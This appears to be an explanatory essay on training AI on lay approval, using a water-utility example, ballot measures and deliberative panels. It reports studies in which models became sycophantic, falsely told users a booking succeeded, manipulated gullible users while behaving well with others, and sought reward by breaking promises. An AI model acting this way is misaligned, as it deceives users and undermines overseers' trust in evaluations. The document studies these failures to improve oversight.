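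The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that gentle training changes any behaviour roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured over the answers the model gave before training. Under strong training, a few rare answers with very high rewards can account for most of the change and even reverse its direction. If the model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour, training changes it little, because the behaviour hardly varies between answers.

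The calculation also holds the covariance fixed, but a real system may run out of honest ways to please people before it runs out of dishonest ones. Meta's live test of a chatbot trained on predicted hearts suggests something similar. The chatbot received more hearts when training gave them more weight, but the unnecessary goodbyes that Han and colleagues noticed were most common in the version with the highest weight.

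### Do people's ratings favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential early study by Sharma and colleagues, found that sycophancy was common across five AI assistants. It also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same preference in reward models. They took factual questions and added pressure towards a wrong answer, for instance by having the user tentatively suggest one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

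They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. This increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, more so when there were more answers to choose from, and reduced it on the others. So optimising for a reward learned from human judgements can make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority. A version of the model that had gone through full RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it.

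Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do, because that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this. If they are right, residents judging a plan they didn't ask for may be less prone to the bias, although one who wrongly believes the older main is new could still prefer a summary that fits her belief.

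*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, found weaker evidence that human ratings favour agreement. It examined more than 40,000 examples from three collections of human preferences. An AI grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. The grader's judgements matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

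In all three collections, the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the preferred answer was slightly more often the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowd workers choosing the more helpful answer, 8.6 points among users of a public website that compares chatbots, and 1.5 points among raters recruited in five countries to represent a range of values. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was the correct response.

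The averages combine very different results, though. When a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on the public website and 2.3 points against it among the raters from five countries. The raters, instructions and questions all differed between the collections, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

A small gap in the data can still have a large effect on the AI. Leaving out ties, crowd workers preferred the more agreeable answer 1.43 times as often as the less agreeable one. Suppose a reward model turned that ratio into a fixed bonus for agreeing. If two answers were otherwise equal, training would make the agreeable one 2 times as likely as the other with β = 0.5 and 35 times as likely with β = 0.1. In the collection with the smallest gap, it would be 1.2 and 2.7 times as likely. These estimates are pessimistic, because a good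 reward model could learn to give the bonus only when the user is right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge rather than on these human preferences. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge that rewarded it and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. The copies trained on the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and those trained on the opposites 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

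Telling the AI about the user had a bigger effect. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory can make sycophancy worse, and it means an AI can become more agreeable after training ends.

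### Training on feedback that rewards the wrong thing

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model's behaviour would drift when they trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They started with a small model that had already gone through safety training. One AI model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and others simulated the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the model with KTO, a method that learns directly from binary labels.

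In one setting, a user asked the AI to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the AI mentioned the error, and the AI learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use, and the AI learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

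Williams and colleagues then made the simulated public more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Background notes contained hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the AI learned to recognise them from these hints. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the harmful replies, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

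For the water system, this depends on how it presents its plans to residents. It can give each resident a different account of the older main if it answers their questions one by one. If everyone reads the same summary, it can't flatter a few credulous residents without the others noticing.

The experiment shows what happens when an AI is trained on harmful feedback, but not how common such feedback is. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward deception, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. Real travellers would eventually discover that they had no ticket, and some would complain. But the booking result requires only users who can't see what the AI did and who rate it before they find out, and both conditions apply to lay raters of a complex action.

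Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training an AI for user satisfaction affects the truth of its claims. In the experiment, an AI shopping assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They ran 3,600 such scenarios on models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

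| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | Said so after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made these claims much less useful to customers. Suppose half of all products have the feature and the assistant always knows which. Before training, a customer told that a product had the feature could be 88% sure that it did. After training, she could be only 59% sure. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed with multiple-choice questions. The results suggest that it still had the right information but had largely stopped reporting it.

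AI models did the judging in this study. One sorted the assistant's statements into claims that the feature was present, absent or uncertain. Another labelled kinds of misleading language, and its labels matched the majority view of human participants 70% to 90% of the time. Sorting the claims is fairly simple, so errors by the AI judge are unlikely to explain such large changes. The trained models were small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently to the same training.

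*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used human evaluators to study question answering and programming. It concluded that training on an imperfect reward taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. To check that the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the model had no incentive to write convincing explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

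This second result is a problem for approval training even when nobody is deceived. The water system could find a repair schedule that causes less disruption and still get no more votes than before, unless it also learned to explain the schedule well.

### When the AI works out what its grader wants

The effects of training described so far are habits, such as agreeing with users or hiding errors. A capable model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Graders usually reward the behaviour that developers want, so a model that seeks reward usually acts the same as one that is trying to do what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these motives apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

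Researchers took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

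With an early checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. With a checkpoint from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

Tests of coding style gave a similar result. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties unrelated to grading, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to any preference it had read about.

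The graders in that training run were automated, so the experiment doesn't show that approval from lay raters has the same effect. OpenAI also applies safety training to the models it releases, and these checkpoints had none. But if a system trained on approval did learn to think about its raters in this way, it could exploit a weakness in their judgment before any rating had rewarded it for doing so. If the water system had read that residents worry about old pipes, it might leave the older main out of its summary the first time the subject came up. It might also describe the main frankly to raters it expected to check. Højmark and colleagues warn that good results in alignment tests are weaker evidence for a model of this kind, because it would aim to satisfy the test.

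### How this differs from a campaign

The sponsor of a ballot measure also tries to raise approval without improving the proposal, by testing slogans in polls and buying advertisements. This persuasion can help a bad measure as well as a good one. But unlike a campaign, an AI in training changes after every batch of answers and faces no organised opposition.

An AI optimised for lay approval would start out skilled at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, ordinary people moved ratings by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9,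 debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. The debaters were less persuasive than the AI models even though they included four world champions, had picked the subjects and done paid research, and could win large bonuses.

The effect was large enough to change many yes/no answers. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. If 60% of residents opposed a plan and 48% of those opponents changed their minds, approval would rise from 40% to 69%, assuming no supporters turned against it. A short summary would probably persuade residents less than a conversation would.

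Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and messages of about 50 words. With those limits, it lost its lead over the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching. A developer could similarly limit the length of summaries, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

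The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had made things up. In terms of the calculation above, false claims contributed as much appeal as true ones. If attractive false claims are also easier to find than attractive true ones, an AI trained on approval will tend to use more false claims.

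An AI can also persuade people to donate money. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity raised it by 7 pence. The arguments that move people to political action may differ from those that change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier findings that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Clicking yes on a rating screen takes much less commitment than signing a petition, so results on opinions are probably a better guide to how people would rate an AI's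 proposals than results on petitions.

Two experiments have tested chatbots on real ballot measures. In the first, about 500 people talked with AI models that argued for or against a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelics. Opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Scientific American reports that this was the largest shift in a project that also covered national elections in three countries, and that the chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence. Many voters probably had no firm view on psychedelics, which would have made their opinions easier to change than their choice of president.

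The second experiment used a chatbot that informed people without trying to persuade them. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half read the state's official guide to the measure, and the other half could question a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide. The chatbot group answered detailed questions 18% more accurately and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

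The different results probably reflect what the researchers told each chatbot to do. The same kind of technology can argue for a measure or explain it, and rewarding a system for approval encourages it to argue. During the 2026 midterm elections, some political campaigns experimented with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, occasionally to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

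Persuasion of this kind fades, which protects voters more than it protects an AI's training. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A voter who hears a persuasive argument in the spring may have mostly returned to her earlier opinion by November. A rater answers within seconds of reading the summary, when its effect is strongest, and her answer goes into the training data even if she would change it a month later.

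## What improves the verdicts of lay voters and raters?

Few voters can spend a week on one ballot measure. In Oregon, a public commission can pay about twenty people to do so and then print their conclusions for other voters. An AI developer could set up similar panels. It could also change what it asks people, when it asks, or how they answer.

### A panel that studies the measure first

The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review began as a trial in 2010 and became permanent in 2011. The state law that governs it, *ORS 250.139*, requires a panel of 18 to 24 voters, randomly sampled to resemble the electorate in residence, party, voting history and age. The panel meets for at least 24 hours over three to five consecutive days. The ballot measure's sponsors choose two people to argue for it, the commission chooses two to argue against it, and both sides normally get equal time.

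Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues describe the 2012 panels' week in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*. After an orientation on Monday, panellists heard both sides on Tuesday and questioned witnesses they had chosen on Wednesday. They drafted their key findings on Thursday and the arguments for and against on Friday. Oregon printed the resulting one-page statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters. Under *ORS 250.141*, people from both sides can comment on the arguments before the panel files them.

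Voters learn from reading these statements. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 panels in five states, with 10,872 voters. The voters judged whether claims about a ballot measure were true, and reading a panel's statement first raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points. People who read only the statement got 50% right, compared with 44% for people who read only the official voter guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally.

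The effect on votes can be larger. Oregon's Measure 73, in 2010, raised minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and drunk driving. The panel opposed it 21 to 3 (Gastil, 2017, *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making*). In an online experiment, randomly chosen voters read the panel's statement before saying how they would vote. Among those who had decided, 40% planned to vote yes, compared with 66% to 69% in three groups that hadn't read the statement (Gastil and Knobloch, 2010, *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*).

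But only 45% of people who read the statement had decided how to vote, compared with 56% of those who had read nothing about the measure. Among all respondents, including the undecided, the statement cut planned yes votes from about 38% to 18% and raised planned no votes from 18% to 27%. The undecided share rose slightly more than the no votes did, from about 44% to 55%.

The panel's arguments probably influenced readers more than its verdict did, because in a separate telephone survey, most people who had read the statement didn't know how the panel had voted.

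It is harder to say whether the new votes were better. Gastil argues that nobody can say with authority which political judgements are better. In the pooled experiments, the statement on Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 that didn't improve people's factual accuracy. It may have raised considerations that the true/false questions didn't cover, or its critical tone may have put people off. The measure passed with 57% of the vote, partly because many people never saw the statement. In 2012, 44% of voters read the panel's statement on one measure and 53% read the one on another. An AI developer could avoid this problem by showing a panel's statement to every rater.

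### What panels cost, and whether an AI could win them over

Panels are expensive. Members in Oregon receive roughly the average daily wage and travel expenses, but the legislature has provided no public money, according to a 2017 information sheet on the Oregon Legislature's website. Private donors have paid for the reviews. Organisers shortened the reviews from five days to four and cut the panels from 24 people to about 20, partly to save money. ORS 250.149 requires the commission to check before each general election whether it can afford any panels.

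Twenty people working seven hours a day for four days spend 560 hours on one measure. In that time, lay raters could judge 56,000 news articles at 36 seconds each, the pace in Allen and colleagues' experiment. A developer could therefore send only a small share of an AI's plans to panels. It could choose those plans at random and penalise the AI whenever a panel found that a summary had hidden a defect.

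In an earlier example, a gentle summary raised approval of a risky water plan from 35% to 58%. That adds 0.94 to the plan's log-odds score. Hiding the defect stops being worthwhile, on average, when

penalty > 0.94 / (share of plans reviewed × chance that a panel finds the defect)

If panels find 80% of the hidden defects in the plans they review, the penalty has to be about 12 when they review one plan in ten and about 1,200 when they review one in a thousand. Training responds poorly to such a large, rare penalty, because the AI may propose thousands of plans before it incurs one.

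An AI trained on the panels' verdicts would also learn what persuades panels. Panels would be harder to persuade than ordinary raters, because paid opponents could look for flaws and the panel could call witnesses the AI hadn't chosen. Panel members also influence one another, so their errors aren't independent, though the jury theorem assumes they are. On the day the panel drafted its findings in the 2012 review of a tax measure, 9 of the 24 members reported feeling pressure, at least occasionally, to agree with something they weren't sure about.

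### More than two options

Some referendums give voters an alternative proposal, whereas a panel only helps them judge the original one. In Switzerland, voters may face both a citizens' initiative and a counter-proposal. They vote yes or no on each, then choose which should win if both pass.

Giving voters more options can reduce status quo bias. In a Dutch survey experiment with 3,445 respondents, people voted for the status quo less often when they considered several proposals. Their answers were also highly consistent, so the extra choice didn't seem to confuse them. But Wagenaar points out in *Status Quo Bias in Multi-Option Referendum Designs* that the rules for counting votes can bring the bias back. If a proposal needs an outright majority, three popular alternatives may divide the support for change and all fail.

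The counting rule can even change which proposal wins. In the worked example's town, residents' ideal water budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the fallback is 20, and the proposals are 21, 50 and 80.

| How residents vote | Winner | Support for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to each proposal | 21 | 79.5% |
| One favourite each, including the fallback | 80 | 35% |
| A choice between each pair of options | 50 | 64.5% to 65% against each rival |

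Only the pairwise choices select the budget at the middle of public opinion. The vote for a single favourite is also easy to manipulate. Without the proposal for 21, the fallback and 80 would tie at 35%. Adding 21 takes 14.5 points from the fallback, so 80 wins. An AI that was rewarded for spending and wrote its own alternatives could learn to add a trivial option like 21 to split the opposing vote.

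Pairwise choices resist this trick, but they take longer, since four options make six pairs. They also can't help if every option is bad. A developer could address this by having the city's engineers, or a second AI with a different objective, write some of the options. The options should always include the status quo.

### Rubrics or simple preferences?

A rubric is a list of criteria that raters score separately, so each point of the final score has a stated reason. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics are more reliable than asking people what they prefer, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause.

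For each task, the researchers told an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer. On some tasks, a lawyer scored all three answers with a rubric written by legal experts. On others, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs. The researchers then checked how often each method ranked the answer from the higher level first.

Preferences did so 66.9% of the time and rubrics 54.2%, with a rubric tie counting as half. Preferences were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, while each rubric score took 4.7 minutes. The rubrics did poorly partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. The criteria often didn't cover the ways the answers differed.

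However, the better answers also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and collected 300 new judgements. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the preferences would be right about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may correct too much, because a good legal analysis often has to be long to cover every point.

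Whether the lawyers liked length or thoroughness matters for training, because if they liked length, an AI could earn their approval by padding its answers. A rubric leaves less room for this, but encourages the AI to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect everything else. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of judgement, but they cite other work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences.

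Lay raters could only use a rubric about things they can see without legal or engineering knowledge, such as whether a summary of the water plan gives the date each pipe last failed. An AI trained on that rubric would learn to include a date. Unless someone checked the dates against the city's records, it would get the same reward for a false date as for a true one.

### Asking about principles instead of actions

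A resident who can't assess an old water main may still have a clear view on whether a city should risk people's water supply to save money. Developers have therefore tried asking the public for principles and having an AI apply them.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants used an online platform called Polis to agree or disagree with short statements, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Most statements were uncontroversial, but people disagreed about some, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

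Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles, called a constitution, and used it to train a small model. In this method, an AI compares possible answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ratings. The public's constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

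On tests of language and mathematics, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on the staff's constitution, and people found the two equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine categories, such as age and disability. Public principles therefore needn't make a model worse, but these tests didn't measure whether the participants would have agreed with how the model applied their principles to particular cases. Anthropic's researchers had to remove duplicate statements, decide how much support a statement needed and reword the statements for training, so they kept some of an agenda setter's power.

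OpenAI later combined principles with concrete cases. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on AI. In *Collective alignment* (2025), it reported asking more than 1,000 people worldwide to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't.

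This approach is useful because a principle that everyone accepts can leave the hard decision unsettled. Nearly every resident would agree that the water system should be both safe and affordable, but they could still disagree about how much extra to pay for a lower risk of a burst main. Specific cases show which trade-offs people would accept, but only if people understand the cases. OpenAI's questions were also about what an AI should say, not about complex actions.

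People vote on principles before the AI has proposed anything, so an AI trained for approval can't word them to suit a particular plan. But somebody still has to decide whether each plan follows them. If an AI judge decides, the AI planning the water system will learn to write plans that look compliant to the judge. The judge may have more knowledge of pipes than a resident does, but it has to apply the principles to every plan, which gives the planning AI many chances to find the judge's mistakes.

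The public could also make decisions before any training begins. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should have a say in whether to build an AI for a given purpose, which data it learns from and what it is rewarded for. They accept that most affected people aren't experts, and suggest that people deliberate first or that organisations represent them. Residents might find it easier to decide whether an AI should manage their water than to judge a thousand of its plans.

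### Filling in votes that nobody cast

People soon tire of answering questions about many separate proposals, so some researchers have used AI to predict the missing answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 that appeared in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

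The study trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as their age, education and political leaning, then had each model predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did more than apply the rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies. When left-leaning volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals over one outside his programme, every model predicted the choice at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for that rule.

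The predictions were most useful when there was little real data. The researchers measured how well a sample reproduced the proposals' popularity in the whole group, using a statistic (R²) that is 100% for a perfect match. A random 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, scored about 30%. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

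This could make public input much cheaper, but it can't make the votes better judged, because a model that predicts people accurately also predicts the mistakes they share. The model can also add unfairness. All six models predicted left-leaning people better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate.

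A reward model in RLHF also predicts votes, so predicted votes have the same weakness when used for training. The Brazilian policies came from politicians who never saw the models' predictions, but training an AI to write policies that score well on those predictions would favor wording that the models overrate.

### Statements that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine also predicts people's verdicts, but those people then say whether the predictions were right. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the study, mostly in groups of about five, and discussed subjects such as the voting age and immigration.

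Each participant first wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The participants ranked these and wrote criticisms, which the system used to produce a revised statement. Both models had been trained on earlier participants' ratings, which are a form of lay approval.

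Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges rated the AI's as clearer and fairer. After the process, agreement within the groups had risen by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view.

The system succeeded at a task that suits lay raters unusually well. The participants could read the whole statement in a minute, and each knew best whether it reflected her own opinion. They didn't have to predict consequences, because nobody acted on the statement. A statement can therefore win their approval and still rest on a factual mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed the older main was new, a perfect statement of their shared view would include the error.

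Because the stakes were small, participants also had little reason to cheat. If a council acted on the statements, some participants would try to manipulate the system. Gudiño-Rosero simulated this with data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment, inserting text designed to make a language model favour one side or ignore another. Gudiño-Rosero considers such attacks a real vulnerability and tests defences, including a detector for suspicious text and further training. Stronger training on approval could also favour vague statements, since nobody has a reason to object to a sentence that commits the group to nothing.

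### Judging a rule after living under it

With all these remedies, people still judge something before they have seen its results. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), an AI system designed a rule for sharing money, and people voted on it only after playing a game under it.

In each round, one of four players received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the game. The players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. They played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then voted on which to use for the last ten. They earned real money, so they had a reason to choose well.

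An example shows why it helps to play the game before voting. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all four contribute all their coins. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. An equal split pays each player 6.4, while a rule that returns each contribution with its growth pays the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each. The three poorer players should vote for the equal split.

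But the rich player loses 3.6 coins a round under the equal split and will probably stop contributing. If the others still put in everything, the fund grows from 6 coins to 9.6, and each player receives 2.4, which is less than the 3.2 the poorer players would get under the other rule. The poorer players might not foresee this when they read the two rules, but they would notice it within a few rounds.

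The researchers trained the AI on simulated players that imitated how real people had contributed and voted. It came up with a rule that none of the usual political philosophies would suggest, which rewarded people for contributing a large share of their coins. A poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did better than a rich one who gave 2 out of 10, and anyone who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back. When new groups of real people tried the rule, most voted for it over an equal split, over a rule that returned each person's own contribution with its growth, and over a rule based on the share of their coins that people contributed.

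This is the most encouraging case for training on mass approval, because the AI optimised its rule against a model of the voters and real voters still liked the result. It probably succeeded in large part because the results were quick and visible. The players saw their earnings after every round, and the rule's whole effect on them appeared within minutes. The AI wrote no summary and could not hide a loss, so it could win votes only by changing what people earned. In terms of the earlier calculation, there was very little appeal, apart from quality, for the AI to optimise.

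Small stakes helped because the researchers could let people live under bad rules without harming anyone. A city can't try fifty ways of running its water supply to see which fail. Small stakes don't make people better judges, though, and may even make them careless. The experiment didn't vary the delay, the stakes or the visibility of the results, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

In many games, three of the four players were poorer than the fourth, so a rule could win a majority by taking from one person. Speed doesn't remove this weakness in the votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority and say they are not proposing government by AI.

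### Could residents judge the water system this way?

The developer of the water system could wait until each closure ended and then ask residents whether they approved of it. A soothing summary would influence residents much less if they had just had six weeks of low water pressure. Waiting would also fix the problem in Williams and colleagues' simulated booking task, where users gave a thumbs-up before discovering that they had no ticket.

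Waiting for people to try a plan before they judge it is slow. A city that tried six-week plans one after another would finish fewer than nine a year, while Han and colleagues used more than a million examples to train Meta's chatbot. The developer could use the few late verdicts to correct the many early ones, for example by training the reward model to predict how people will feel after six weeks instead of how they feel about the summary.

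Late verdicts still miss rare disasters. Suppose a sound plan gets 70% approval when it is finished. A cheaper plan that relies on the older main gets 75% if the main holds, but only 5% if it bursts, which happens one time in twenty. The risky plan's average approval is

0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 5% = 71.5%

With β = 0.1, training makes the risky plan about twice as likely as the sound one, even though residents have seen every burst and voted no in response. A resident whose home flooded can only vote no, so the average would be almost the same if the burst had also shut down a hospital. For the reward to reflect the size of the harm, the developer would have to measure the damage separately and subtract it.

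An AI that knows people will judge it later also has a reason to influence what they find out. The players in the sharing game could count their own coins. Residents would notice a burst main but not one that had nearly burst, and they might depend on the water system itself to report the near miss.
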